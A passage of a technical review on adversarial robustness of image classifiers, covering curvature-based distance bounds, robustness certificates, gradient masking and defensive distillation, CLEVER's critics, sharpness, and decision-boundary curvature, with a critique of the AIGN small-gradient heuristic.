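A limit on score curvature makes the gradient at the input informative again. Suppose the score gradient has norm g at x and changes by at most v per unit of distance. At distance r its norm is then at most g + vr, and its average norm over the path is at most g + vr/2. Over that distance the score gap can fall by at most

gr + ½vr²

The label can't change until this fall equals the gap. The gradient at x limits the fall over the first part of the path, and the curvature bound limits it over the rest. For a twice-differentiable score, v bounds the absolute eigenvalues of the Hessian throughout the region.

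For F(x) = x² − 1 at x = 3, g = 6 and v = 2. Solving 6r + r² = 8 gives a guaranteed distance of 1.12. This is slightly better than the 1 obtained from the largest gradient, because the new calculation limits the average gradient along the path and not just its maximum. It is still well below the true distance of 2, because the limit v allows the slope to get steeper on the way to the boundary, whereas here it gets gentler.

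Curvature is a danger only when it makes the score gap fall faster than its straight-line approximation. If the gap is convex, it never falls below that approximation, so the linearised distance is a valid lower bound. The sign is reversed for the loss, because an attack raises it, so the danger there comes from large positive eigenvalues.

### The 2018 curvature theorem

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues applied this reasoning to the loss of a two-class network. Their theorem uses three quantities at a correctly classified input:

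- g is the norm of the loss gradient.
- v is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss, assumed not to be negative.
- c is the amount by which the loss still has to rise for the label to change.

With the log loss, the predicted label changes when the probability of the correct class falls to one half and the loss reaches log 2, so c is log 2 minus the current loss.

The theorem assumes that the loss near x equals its quadratic approximation, which consists of its current value, a linear term from the gradient and a quadratic term from the Hessian. The shortest perturbation r* that changes the label in this quadratic model satisfies

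‖r*‖ ≥ (g/v) × [√(1 + 2vc/g²) − 1]

For any perturbation of length r, the linear term can raise the loss by at most gr and the quadratic term by at most ½vr². The label can therefore change only if gr + ½vr² is at least c. Solving this inequality for r ≥ 0 gives the formula.

Moving the input along u, the unit eigenvector with eigenvalue v, gives an upper bound. Let g now stand for the gradient vector. At distance r along u, the quadratic term adds the full ½vr² to the loss, but the linear term adds only |g·u|r. The point on this line where the loss has risen by c is an adversarial example in the quadratic model, so the shortest perturbation can't be longer than the distance to that point. The upper bound is the same formula with |g·u| in place of the gradient norm.

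The two bounds coincide when the gradient points along the top eigenvector. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured this alignment on 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images, on a scale where 1 is perfect alignment and two random directions would score about 0.02. The average was 0.43 before adversarial fine-tuning and 0.90 after. With c = g = v = 1, the bounds put the distance between 0.73 and 1.05 for an alignment of 0.43, and between 0.73 and 0.78 for an alignment of 0.90.

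Part of the alignment may come from the loss function. If the score gap between two classes is linear, the log loss curves only along the gradient. The value of 0.90 is therefore what we would expect if fine-tuning had made the scores nearly linear.

The lower bound depends on both the gradient and the curvature. The table sets c = 1 for simplicity, although for the log loss c can't exceed log 2 (about 0.69).

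| Largest eigenvalue v | g = 1 | g = 0.1 | g = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.14 |

As g falls to zero, the bound approaches √(2c/v). Reducing g to zero nearly doubles the bound when v = 1, from 0.73 to 1.41, but adds only about 7% when v = 100. So when curvature is high, even a zero gradient barely increases the distance the theorem guarantees.

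How much the gradient affects the bound depends on the ratio 2vc/g². If the ratio is much smaller than 1, the bound is close to c/g, and halving the gradient nearly doubles the bound. If it is much larger than 1, curvature determines the bound and the gradient barely matters. Lowering g increases the ratio, so for a given curvature and c, the bound depends least on the exact size of the gradient when the gradient is smallest. This is a difficulty for AIGN, which selects the images with the smallest gradients without measuring their curvature.

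### Where the quadratic assumption fails

The theorem's lower bound holds for the quadratic model, and the real loss can rise much faster. The three inputs from the earlier table, whose scores are exactly linear, make a simple test. Applying the formula to their log loss gives these results:

| Input | True distance | Loss gradient g | Loss curvature v | Theorem's lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
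| A | 2 | 0.036 | 0.071 | 3.89 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.51 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.005 | 0.086 | 3.96 |

The formula is nearly right for B, where the network is unsure. For C it gives a "lower bound" almost eight times the true distance, and it ranks C as the safest of the three. The log loss is so flat at C that its gradient and curvature nearly vanish, and the quadratic model extends this flatness far beyond the point where the actual loss turns upwards. Adding the Hessian of the loss therefore doesn't fix saturation. Using the score gap instead does fix it here, because the score gap has zero curvature and the formula reduces to the exact distance.

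The scores of a ReLU network are piecewise linear, so the Hessian of each score is zero wherever it exists and misses the changes in gradient, which all happen at the kinks between pieces. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues instead measure curvature by comparing the gradients at two points a small but finite distance apart. This describes the neighbourhood better than the Hessian does, but it doesn't put an upper bound on how much the gradient can change.

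### Certificates without the quadratic assumption

A certificate is a distance within which the label provably can't change. *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks* (Singla and Feizi, 2020) obtains one by bounding the Hessian of the score gap over all of input space. It starts from the exact problem of finding the boundary point closest to x, which means minimising ½‖x′ − x‖² over all x′ where F(x′) = 0. This is hard because the boundary can have any shape.

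They replace it with a problem that has no constraint, minimising

½‖x′ − x‖² + ηF(x′)

for a fixed number η. On the boundary the second term is zero, so the minimum over all points can't exceed half the squared distance to the boundary. Every η therefore gives a valid lower bound. The first term is a bowl with a curvature of 1 in every direction. If η is small enough compared with the curvature bounds, the second term can't overcome the bowl, and the sum has no misleading local minima. An optimiser can then find its minimum reliably. Singla and Feizi search for the allowed η that gives the largest bound. If the point they end up with lies on the boundary, it is provably the closest boundary point, and the certificate is exact.

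How often this happens depends on the network. Singla and Feizi trained fully connected networks on MNIST with a penalty on the curvature bound and found provably closest boundary points for 44% of inputs in the two-layer network, 23% in the three-layer network and 20% in the four-layer network. Without the penalty, the figures were 2.2%, 0.12% and 0.01%.

The method's weak point is its curvature bound. For networks with more than two layers, Singla and Feizi calculate the bound from products of weight norms, so it can greatly exceed the actual curvature in deep networks. In ordinarily trained networks, the average certificate fell from 0.49 with two layers to 0.07 with three and 0.005 with four. On the same networks, the certificate from CROWN, a method that encloses the network between linear functions, fell only from 0.28 to 0.25 and 0.20. The hundredfold drop therefore probably comes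 mostly from the loose curvature bound rather than from a collapse in the margins. The method also needs smooth activations, although Singla and Feizi developed a variant for two-layer ReLU networks.

Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2024), in *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, turn the 2018 formula into a certificate. They use the score gap F instead of the loss, and a proven limit L on how fast its gradient can change:

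certified distance = [√(‖∇F‖² + 2LF) − ‖∇F‖] / L

With several rival classes, the certified distance is the smallest of the values calculated for each rival. The derivation given above for a limited change in gradient applies to any score that satisfies the limit, even if the score isn't quadratic or lacks second derivatives at some points. The certified distance is always shorter than the linearised distance and approaches it as L falls to zero.

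The argument about small gradients holds when two inputs have the same score gap and curvature limit, because the one with the smaller score gradient then has the longer certified distance. The formula requires all three quantities, and it uses the gradient of the score, not of the loss.

Entesari and colleagues also work out when the gradient improves on a plain Lipschitz guarantee. Suppose the gap is 2, the gradient norm at the input is 1, and the largest gradient norm anywhere is 4. The Lipschitz guarantee is 2 / 4 = 0.5. With a curvature limit of 4, the certified distance is 0.78. At a limit of 12 it is 0.5, the same as the Lipschitz guarantee, and at 40 it is only 0.29. A small local gradient is therefore useful only if one can also show that the gradient won't grow too quickly. To get tighter curvature limits, Entesari and colleagues bound the change in the gradient only between the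 given input and other points, instead of between any two points.

The same reasoning can prove that an input is vulnerable. If ‖∇F‖² is at least 2LF, a step against the gradient must reach the boundary within

[‖∇F‖ − √(‖∇F‖² − 2LF)] / L

A large enough score gradient proves that the boundary is near, but a small gradient alone does not prove that it is far. Whether the boundary is far then depends on F and L.

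Entesari and colleagues applied both certificates to a six-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 with a curvature penalty. It classified 56.19% of clean test images correctly. At an l2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14, they certified 47.16% of the images as both correct and safe. They also proved that 645 of the 10,000 images could be attacked within that radius, so robust accuracy is at most 49.74%. PGD lowered this upper limit to 48.46%, which places the network's robust accuracy between 47.16% and 48.46%.

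Certificates this good depend on how the network is trained. In a separate comparison, another network of the same design reached 62.1% clean accuracy and 52.1% certified accuracy when trained with the curvature penalty. An ordinarily trained version reached 61.9% clean accuracy but zero certified accuracy. The method therefore gives no grounds for calling any of the ordinary network's low-gradient images safe at that radius. Some of them may still be hard to attack, because certification can also fail when the curvature bound is loose.

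### Adding the local Hessian

The 2018 theorem uses each input's own Hessian but assumes that it stays constant nearby. The 2020 and 2024 certificates drop this assumption and use a worst-case bound on curvature instead. *Hierarchical End-to-End Taylor Bounds for Complete Neural Network Verification* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) combines the local Hessian with a proven bound on how fast the Hessian can change.

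Applied to a score gap, their method limits the fall over a distance r to

gr + ½λr² + (1/6)Kr³

where g is the norm of the score gradient at the input, λ measures the curvature there in the dangerous direction (counted as zero if negative), and K is the limit on the change in the Hessian. The cubic term pays for dropping the quadratic assumption. For example, if the gap is 1, the gradient is 0 and λ = 1, the quadratic model gives a distance of 1.41. With K = 6, the guaranteed distance is 0.86.

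The method also computes two simpler bounds, one from the Lipschitz constant alone and one from the local gradient and a worst-case curvature limit, and uses whichever bound is tightest. The local gradient helps at small distances when its norm is well below the Lipschitz constant and the curvature limit is moderate. The local Hessian also helps most at small distances, before the cubic term dominates.

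Entesari and Fazlyab tested this on a small network that controls a simulated quadrotor drone. The network has six inputs and two hidden layers of 32 units. Their verifier divides the region of possible inputs into smaller boxes until its bounds are accurate enough. At the looser of two tolerances, adding second-order information cut the number of boxes from about 908,000 to 120,000 and the running time from 320 to 109 seconds. At the stricter tolerance, it cut the number of boxes from about 1.6 million to 435,000, but the running time only from 555 to 531 seconds. The experiment doesn't show that the approach would give useful certificates for an image classifier, which has thousands of inputs and many more layers.

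### How wrong the linearised distance can be

A certificate gives a safe distance, but one may also want to know how far the linearised distance is from the true one. Yueksel proves a bound on this error. Let d be the linearised distance, L a limit on the norm of the Hessian, and γ the smallest gradient norm in a ball around x that contains both the end of the linear step and a closest boundary point. Then

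|true distance − d| ≤ Ld² / (2γ)

If the score were linear, the score gap would be zero at the end of the linear step. Any remaining gap is therefore due to curvature and is at most ½Ld². Following the gradient from there reduces this gap by at least γ per unit of distance, so the boundary is at most Ld²/(2γ) further on, and the true distance can't be much longer than d. A similar expansion around x shows that it can't be much shorter.

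The argument assumes that the gradient path reaches the boundary and that the gradient norm stays at least γ along the way, which Yueksel calls a strong assumption. The argument fails if the path crosses a flat spot, where the norm drops below γ.

The bound is weakest for small gradients, because as the gradient shrinks, the possible error grows faster than the linearised distance. Since γ can't exceed the gradient norm at x, the error bound is at least LF²/(2‖∇F‖³). Suppose the score gap and L are both 1. If the gradient norm is 2, the linearised distance is 0.5 and the error bound could be as small as 0.06. If the gradient norm is 0.5, the linearised distance is 2 but the error bound is at least 4.

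Yueksel's analysis also explains why the direction of the error followed the sign of the curvature so closely in the 80 small models. For a correctly classified image, the gap left after the linear step is ½κd² plus a remainder, where κ is the second derivative of the score gap along the step. The step falls short when κ is positive and goes too far when κ is negative. In Yueksel's setting the signs are reversed, because the rejected person's score is negative and the step raises it. The remainder can outweigh the κ term when the curvature is close to zero or changes quickly along the step. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, the share of steps that reached the favourable side was on average 8.2 percentage points below the share with favourable curvature.

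Yueksel also proves that no rule using only the value and gradient of the score can always avoid both overstating and understating the distance to the boundary. Suppose the score gap and slope are both 1, so the linearised distance is 1. The boundary lies at 0.85 if the second derivative along the step is −0.4, and at 1.38 if it is +0.4. Any such rule must give the same answer in both cases because the value and gradient are the same. An answer that doesn't overstate the first distance understates the second by at least 0.53. This is a worst-case result for a single point, and in a particular population of images most scores might bend the same way.

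One more evaluation of the network, at the end of the linear step, can supply much of the missing information. The curvature along the step is approximately twice the score gap at that point divided by d². For F(x) = x² − 1 at x = 3, the step ends at about x = 1.67, where the gap is about 1.78. The estimated curvature is 2, and the quadratic with that curvature reaches zero at a distance of exactly 2. The estimate is exact here because F is quadratic. In general, its error depends on how fast the curvature changes along the step.

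A better estimate is still not a guarantee. Yueksel tested a closely related rule that computes the curvature from the Hessian at x, and on average only 28.9% of its steps reached the boundary, because even a slight underestimate leaves the step short. Even the exact crossing point along the gradient direction gives only an upper bound on the input margin, so it can overstate how safe an image is when the boundary is closer in another direction.

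## When a small gradient does not mean a distant boundary

Guaranteeing a minimum distance to the boundary requires the score gap and a limit on curvature as well as the gradient. AIGN uses only the loss gradient, which can be tiny even right beside the boundary. Known counterexamples produce small gradients near the boundary in different ways, and some are easier to answer than others.

### Rescaling the scores

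Multiplying all of a network's scores by ten leaves every label and every input margin unchanged. The score gap and the score gradient both grow tenfold, so the linearised distance doesn't change either. The loss gradient does change, by a factor that differs from input to input. With two classes its norm becomes

10 × ‖∇F‖ × σ(−10F)

After scaling, the norm of the loss gradient is more than five times the original at a score gap of 0.1, but about 400 trillion times smaller at a gap of 4. This contradicts the premise that scaling alone does not produce small loss gradients.

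Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2025), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, multiplied the last-layer weights of a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, by factors of up to 100. With the original weights, ten steps of PGD at 8/255 lowered its accuracy to 0%. With weights 100 times larger, accuracy under the same attack was 93%, as high as on clean images. Yet the adversarial examples from the original network always fooled the rescaled networks. PGD had stopped finding adversarial examples that still existed, and the margins had not grown.

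AIGN compares images within one model, where all of them share the same scale, but changing that scale can still change how the images rank by loss gradient. It does not change how they rank by linearised distance. Suppose one input has a score gap of 1 and a score gradient of 1, and another has a gap of 2 and a gradient of 4. If the score is linear, their distances to the boundary are 1 and 0.5. Their loss gradients are 0.27 and 0.48, so the more distant input has the smaller gradient, as the claim predicts. Multiplying the scores by ten leaves the distances unchanged but makes the loss gradients 0.00045 and 0.00000008, so the more distant input now has the larger gradient.

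This happens because the scale of the scores determines which factor of the loss gradient dominates. When all the scores are close to zero, σ(−F) is about one half, so ranking inputs by loss gradient is nearly the same as ranking them by score gradient. When the scores are very large, σ(−F) shrinks so fast with F that the ranking depends almost entirely on the score gap. Distance to the boundary depends on the ratio of the score gap to the score gradient, so neither ranking matches the ranking by distance.

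In practice, training sets the scale, which can keep changing as training continues. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 for different lengths of time. The average loss-gradient norm on test images was 0.254 after 20 epochs and 0.068 after 100. AutoAttack at 8/255, the usual epsilon, lowered the accuracy of both networks to 0%, so the smaller gradient brought no robustness at that radius. Their margins may still have differed below it.

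### Rescalings that are not linear

Yueksel proves a more general result for a two-class score. Let ψ be any smooth, strictly increasing function with ψ(0) = 0. Replacing the score F with ψ(F) preserves every decision, because the new score has the same sign as the old one. Wherever ψ has a positive slope, the chain rule gives

new score gradient = ψ′(F) × ∇F

new linearised distance = |ψ(F)| / (ψ′(F) × ‖∇F‖)

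new curvature = ψ′(F) × κ + ψ″(F) × ‖∇F‖²

where κ is the old curvature along the gradient direction. Only multiplication by a positive constant leaves all linearised distances unchanged.

The softmax is a familiar example. With two classes, the correct class's probability minus one half is an increasing function of F and equals zero on the boundary, so it could equally be used as the score. Its linearised distance is sinh(F) / ‖∇F‖, where sinh, the hyperbolic sine, grows exponentially. Inputs A, B and C from the earlier table have true distances of 2, 0.5 and 0.5, but linearising the probability instead of the score gives 13.6, 0.59 and 93. C now appears by far the safest, although its score is exactly linear and its boundary is as close as B's.

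Yueksel also constructs a family of rescalings that can set the linearised distance at a given input to any positive number and give the curvature either sign. He applied five of them to models trained on COMPAS, German and Adult, data sets on criminal reoffending, credit and income. None of the rescalings changed any decision, but on each data set the share of rejected people whose single recommended step ended on the accepted side ranged from 0 to 1 across the five. The order of the training methods he compared did not reverse.

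The defender's reply that all images share one model partly works here too, because the same ψ then applies to every input. It multiplies the score gradients of inputs with equal score gaps by the same factor, which preserves their order by gradient. It also preserves the order of all inputs by score gap. But it can reverse the order by gradient, or by linearised distance, of two inputs whose gaps differ. Comparing gradients among images with similar score gaps is therefore reasonable, but a ranking of a whole training set by gradient size depends partly on which increasing function of the score the network outputs.

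### Saturation and defensive distillation

Defensive distillation, an early defence, owed its apparent success to rescaling. It uses a softmax with a temperature T, a number that divides the scores before the softmax turns them into probabilities. In the procedure described in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016), a developer trains a network at a high temperature and records the probabilities it assigns to the training images at that temperature. The developer then trains a second network of the same size, at the same temperature, to reproduce those probabilities. For deployment, the developer resets the temperature to 1, which is meant to make the predictions more confident, according to *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016).

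The second network has learned scores that are a suitable size after division by T, so without the division they are T times larger. If T is 100, a score gap that counted as 4 during training counts as 400 in deployment. The factor σ(−400) is about 10⁻¹⁷⁴, which rounds to zero in 32-bit floating point.

The attack fails because small gradient entries round to zero. FGSM and PGD use only the sign of each entry, so small entries work as well as large ones. But the sign of zero is zero, so the attack leaves that pixel value unchanged. *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016) restored the gradients by dividing the scores by T before the softmax. It concludes that the distilled network is no more secure than an ordinary one. Croce and Hein found the same weakness in a CIFAR-10 defence from 2019. Almost every entry of its loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD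 achieved little until they divided the scores by a constant.

Saturation can be harder to spot than this. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2021) examines a defence that weights some training images more heavily in the loss than others. It reports masking that is hard to detect unless the attack rescales the scores.

One solution is to use the score gradient, which doesn't contain the factor that saturates, but it must be combined with the score gap to give a distance. AIGN instead averages the gradient norm over all of training, including early epochs when the network's predictions were still uncertain. Suppose an image's gradient norm is 1 until the network learns the image and 0 afterwards. Over 100 epochs, an image learned after 10 epochs has an AIGN of 0.1, and one learned after 40 has an AIGN of 0.4. Saturation late in training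 doesn't change this order. But AIGN then measures how quickly the network learned each image, and the distance formula doesn't imply that quickly learned images have larger margins in the finished network, so this has to be tested by experiment.

### Goodfellow's staircase and the reply

Sampling many gradients doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, argued that masking defeats CLEVER, which estimates the largest score gradient in a ball from random samples. The construction starts with any vulnerable network g and puts a rounding step h in front of it:

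f(x) = g(h(x)), with h(x) = ceil(cx) / c

Here ceil rounds up to the next whole number. With c = 255, h rounds each pixel value up to the nearest of the 256 levels that image files use. It leaves an image already at those levels unchanged, so any adversarial example saved in an ordinary image file still works. Between levels f is constant, so the sampled gradients are all zero with probability one, and CLEVER rates the network as highly robust.

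CLEVER is meant only for functions with a finite Lipschitz constant, and a staircase has none. Goodfellow therefore replaces each jump with a steep ramp. As the ramps get narrower, the chance that any of a fixed number of samples lands on one approaches zero.

For images the ramps have to be extremely narrow. Goodfellow's illustration uses ramps a fifth as wide as a step, but a random point in CIFAR-10's input space has 3,072 pixel values, some of which would almost certainly lie on such ramps. For 512,000 samples to have a good chance of missing every ramp, the ramps would have to be narrower than about a billionth of a step. For most pixel values, 32-bit numbers can't represent differences that small, so on a computer the function would jump anyway.

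This fits Goodfellow's second argument, which is about computers in general. Rounding makes any function a computer evaluates either constant or discontinuous, so strictly speaking no implemented network meets CLEVER's conditions. Sigmoid units inside a network can also saturate until their gradients round to zero. CLEVER has no check for this, so a good score could mean either that the network is robust or that the estimate has failed.

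Weng, Zhang and colleagues, who created CLEVER, replied the same year in *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018). They point out that they compute gradients of the scores rather than the probabilities, which avoids saturation in the softmax. They add that random samples are likely to fall outside a small masked region around the image. For a layer such as the staircase, they use backward pass differentiable approximation, which sends the image through h as usual but computes the gradient as if h left its input unchanged. This is reasonable because h(x) is close to x. The technique requires knowing about the layer, and they describe CLEVER as a tool for designers who know how their network works.

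They tested the technique on a 121-layer DenseNet, an ImageNet classifier, using 100 images and two masking layers. One layer cut each colour channel from eight bits to three, and the other applied JPEG compression. Neither layer inflated the average CLEVER score when the target was the second most likely class. The score was 0.142 without a masking layer, 0.102 with fewer bits and 0.115 with JPEG.

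The reply works against masking that the user knows about and can bypass, but not against failures the user has no warning of. Using the scores avoids saturation in the softmax but not in units deeper inside the network, and training can also produce masking with no separate layer to remove. Weng and colleagues also introduced a second-order version of CLEVER, which samples Hessians instead of gradients. Without the same bypass, the staircase would defeat this version too, because the second derivatives are zero wherever f is constant.

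### Scores whose gradient always has norm 1

Some classifiers are designed so that the size of the score gradient gives no information about the distance to the boundary. In a signed distance classifier, the score gap equals the distance to the boundary on one side and minus that distance on the other. Brau and colleagues note that this distance, as a function of the input, has a gradient of norm exactly 1 almost everywhere. The exceptions include points with two nearest boundary points in different directions.

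*Pay attention to your loss* (2021) proves that if F is the signed distance to the boundary of the most accurate classifier the data allow, the perturbation −F(x)∇F(x) always reaches that boundary, and no shorter perturbation does. A single gradient step is therefore the best possible attack, and the score gap is the largest distance that any certificate could guarantee.

Such scores exist for other boundaries too. *Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (2023) gives a construction for any number of classes. The predicted class gets a score equal to the input's distance to the boundary, and every other class gets zero. The labels stay the same, and no score gap changes by more than 1 per unit of distance. A Lipschitz certificate based on these scores covers exactly the inputs that are safe at the chosen radius. However, computing the scores requires the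 distances one wants to know.

The earlier score F(x) = x² − 1 has boundaries at x = 1 and x = −1, and its linearised distance at x = 3 is 1.33. The score |x| − 1 has the same boundaries and classifies every input the same way. At x = 3 its gap is 2 and its slope is 1, so its linearised distance is 2, which is the true distance.

When the score is a signed distance, its gradient norm is the same almost everywhere, so only the score gap indicates how far away the boundary is. The loss gradient has norm σ(−F) and still ranks correctly classified inputs in the right order, so the claim holds for the kind of gradient AIGN uses. But that ranking comes entirely from the score gap, which can be computed without a gradient.

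A defender can say that ordinary networks are not like this, and that their score gradients may well carry some information. That is fair, and networks with a constrained Lipschitz constant only approximate the ideal. Still, the certificates for such networks don't use the gradient at the input. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) extends the l2 guarantee given earlier to any l_p norm. For a correctly classified input, and scores with a Lipschitz constant of L in that norm, it is

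input margin ≥ 2^((1 − p)/p) × (gap between the two highest scores) / L

The factor in front is 1 for the l1 norm and 1/2 for l-infinity.

### Flat regions on the wrong side

A small gradient or low curvature may also accompany a wrong label. Walter and colleagues, whose paper appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, studied this with a measure called relative sharpness. It describes how the loss curves as the last layer's weights change while the image stays fixed, so it isn't a property of the input gradient. For one image and the cross-entropy loss they derive

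relative sharpness = ‖w‖² × [p_1(1 − p_1) + … + p_K(1 − p_K)] × ‖φ‖²

where w is the last layer's weights and φ is the list of features that enter that layer. The factor in brackets is close to zero whenever one class has a probability near 1. The correct label doesn't appear in the formula, so a confident mistake is as flat as a confident right answer.

To connect this with inputs, Walter and colleagues use the fact that the last layer simply multiplies the features by the weights. A change in the features therefore has the same effect on the scores as some change in the weights with the features fixed. If the features have a Lipschitz constant of L and a norm of at least r, an input perturbation of length δ corresponds to a relative change in the weights of at most Lδ/r. Expanding the loss in the weights then gives

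rise in loss ≤ (L²δ² / 2r²) × relative sharpness + kmL⁶δ³ / (24r³)

for k classes, m features and inputs of norm at most 1. The bound has no first-order term because it assumes that training has reached a minimum. For a single image, this means that the image's own weight gradient must be negligible.

Lower sharpness reduces only the first term, so the second term limits the guaranteed distance even at zero sharpness. With 10 classes, 512 features, r = 1 and an allowed rise of log 2, the limit is about 0.15 if L = 1 and 0.0015 if L = 10. Walter and colleagues conclude that flatness implies robustness near the image but not farther away, and they don't present the bound as a practical certificate.

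Their experiments partly support the claim about small gradients. They moved CIFAR-10 images in 25 small PGD steps, up to an l2 distance of 0.025, and tracked the loss. They repeated this with the last-layer weights multiplied by factors from 0.25 to 50. With large factors, the loss stayed almost constant and then rose sharply. The distance before this rise was longer for images with lower sharpness, although the correlation was weaker on CIFAR-100. But 0.025 is only a twentieth of the common l2 epsilon of 0.5, and the flat neighbourhoods were too small to prevent label changes. Confidence probably explains part of the correlation, because a larger score gap lowers the sharpness and delays the rise in the loss.

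Sharpness was a poor guide when Walter and colleagues compared networks. An adversarially trained ResNet-18 had flat neighbourhoods about 20 times wider than an ordinary one's, yet the trace of its Hessian, the part of relative sharpness that measures curvature, was slightly higher (1.0 against 0.6). They attribute this to the robust network's lower confidence.

More surprisingly, attacked images can end up in large, flat regions where the network is confidently wrong. Walter and colleagues ran ten PGD steps at 8/255 on four kinds of network (ResNet-18, WideResNet-28-4, DenseNet-121 and VGG-11), each trained on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. *The Uncanny Valley* (Walter, Adilova and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the work, reports that on CIFAR-10 the sharpness peaked around the third step and then fell almost to zero. The loss kept rising before it levelled off. The peak marks the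 decision boundary, and the flat regions lie beyond it. Adversarial training moved these regions further away. WideResNets trained with an epsilon of 6/255 or more stayed in sharp regions during 20 attack steps at 12/255, but 50 steps at 24/255 reached the flat regions again.

Sharpness and the loss gradient both depend on confidence, but differently. With two classes, sharpness contains σ(F)σ(−F), which approaches 0 when F is very positive or very negative. The loss gradient contains only σ(−F), which approaches 1 when F is very negative. An image deep in the wrong region therefore has low sharpness but can still have a large loss gradient if the loss uses the true label. The true label of a new image is unknown, and if the loss uses the predicted label instead, the loss gradient of such an image is also close to 0.

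Walter and colleagues' result doesn't refute the claim about training images, which concerns distance from the boundary rather than correctness. An adversarial image in a flat region may be far from the boundary but on the wrong side of it. AIGN also uses training labels, so it would give a confidently misclassified image a high value. The result does rule out treating a flat neighbourhood as evidence that a new image's predicted label is right, since such neighbourhoods exist within 8/255 of ordinary images that belong to another class.

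### Checks for gradient masking

Gomes used SPSA, an attack that doesn't depend on the network's gradients because it uses only the outputs. It estimates a direction from the effect of random perturbations. If SPSA fools the network on more images than a gradient-based attack does at the same epsilon, the gradients are probably misleading, because the gradient-based attack has more information and should do at least as well. Three further signs of masking are a large difference between FGSM and stronger attacks, accuracy that doesn't fall as epsilon grows, and images still classified correctly under an attack with no size limit, which should always succeed because it could turn every picture plain grey.

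The table gives Gomes's results on CIFAR-10 test images for four of the networks, with all attacks at 8/255.

| Training | Loss-gradient norm | Clean | FGSM | PGD | SPSA | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 100 epochs | 0.068 | 97.5% | 43.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, FGSM at 16/255 | 0.742 | 71.0% | 77.0% | 0.0% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, PGD at 8/255 | 0.020 | 66.0% | 35.0% | 29.5% | 39.0% | 27.5% |
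| Adversarial Interpolation | 0.022 | 91.5% | 76.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 39.0% |

The FGSM-trained network classified more images correctly under FGSM than without an attack, but almost none under the other attacks. Its gradients are large because the loss rises steeply beside each image. The loss then falls again, so FGSM's single long step passes over the region where it is high. Masking can therefore occur without small gradients.

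A gradient-free attack may give only a faint sign of masking, as happened with Adversarial Interpolation, a published defence. The gradient-free attack SPSA lowered accuracy to 73.0%, barely below the 73.5% under PGD, yet AutoAttack found adversarial examples for many more images. Clearer signs were that doubling epsilon lowered accuracy under PGD only from 73.5% to 70.0%, and that 4% of images were still classified correctly under the unlimited attack.

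Across all of Gomes's networks, those with small gradients did tend to be more robust. Every network with an average gradient norm below 0.06 kept at least 4% accuracy under AutoAttack, and every network above 0.06 had at most 1.5%. Like the earlier results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, this compares networks, not images within a network. The gradient norm also separates the networks only roughly, because the PGD-trained network and Adversarial Interpolation have nearly equal norms but differ by 11.5 percentage points in accuracy under AutoAttack.

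Another check is to run PGD on the score gap instead of the loss. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) did this for a defence that combines several networks, in case the softmax was hiding useful gradients. It also kept doubling the number of attack steps until accuracy stopped falling. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) explains that the cross-entropy loss is hard to optimise when scores differ by large amounts, and recommends choosing the attack's loss with particular care when a defence has changed the training loss. Croce and Hein note that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient of the score gap, so one of AutoAttack's losses divides the gap by another difference between scores, which cancels the scale.

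The choice of attack matters especially for the claim about easy samples, because PGD on the cross-entropy loss is most likely to fail on images whose loss gradient rounds to zero, and these should be the safest images if the claim is right. In a saturated network, low-gradient images could survive this attack more often than high-gradient ones even if both groups had the same margins. A fair comparison must use an attack on the score gap, or a search for the nearest boundary point, in both groups.

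## How the bending of the boundary changes what an epsilon-ball meets

The counterexamples so far concern distance. Ramesh and colleagues also claim that the boundary bends less near easy images than near hard ones, and testing this requires a measure of bending that depends only on the boundary. Whether a ball of radius epsilon contains an adversarial example depends on the distance to the boundary, but how much of the ball lies on the wrong side also depends on how the boundary bends.

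### A measure of bending

At a point on the boundary between the correct class and a rival, the score gap F is zero and the score gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. The line along the gradient is called the normal, and directions perpendicular to it are called tangent directions because they run along the boundary. A plane containing the normal and one tangent direction u cuts the boundary in a curve. If the circle that best fits this curve near the point has radius R, the boundary curvature in direction u has size 1/R. A flat boundary has infinite R and zero curvature.

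To calculate it, take a step of length s along u. The gradient has no component in this direction, so F changes only through the Hessian H, by ½s² uᵀHu. Returning to F = 0 takes a step along the normal of that size divided by ‖∇F‖. A circle of radius R departs from its tangent by about s²/(2R), so the two expressions match if

curvature in direction u = −uᵀHu / ‖∇F‖

The principal curvatures are the eigenvalues of −H/‖∇F‖ restricted to the tangent directions, and a CIFAR-10 network has 3,071 of them at each boundary point. The minus sign makes the curvature positive where the boundary bends around the input and negative where it bends away. *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) uses the same convention. For example, the boundary of F = 4 − ‖x‖² is a sphere of radius 2. The gradient norm there is 4 and the Hessian is −2 in every direction,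 so all the principal curvatures are ½.

Unlike boundary curvature, score curvature includes the part of the Hessian along the normal and changes when the scores are rescaled. Boundary curvature stays the same even under Yueksel's non-linear rescalings, because the factor ψ′(F) cancels in the division and the term with ψ″(F) acts only along the normal.

The formula uses the gradient at the boundary point, not at the input. For a given Hessian, a smaller gradient at the boundary point means the boundary bends more. So the definition doesn't imply that the boundary is flat at that point when the gradient at the input is small.

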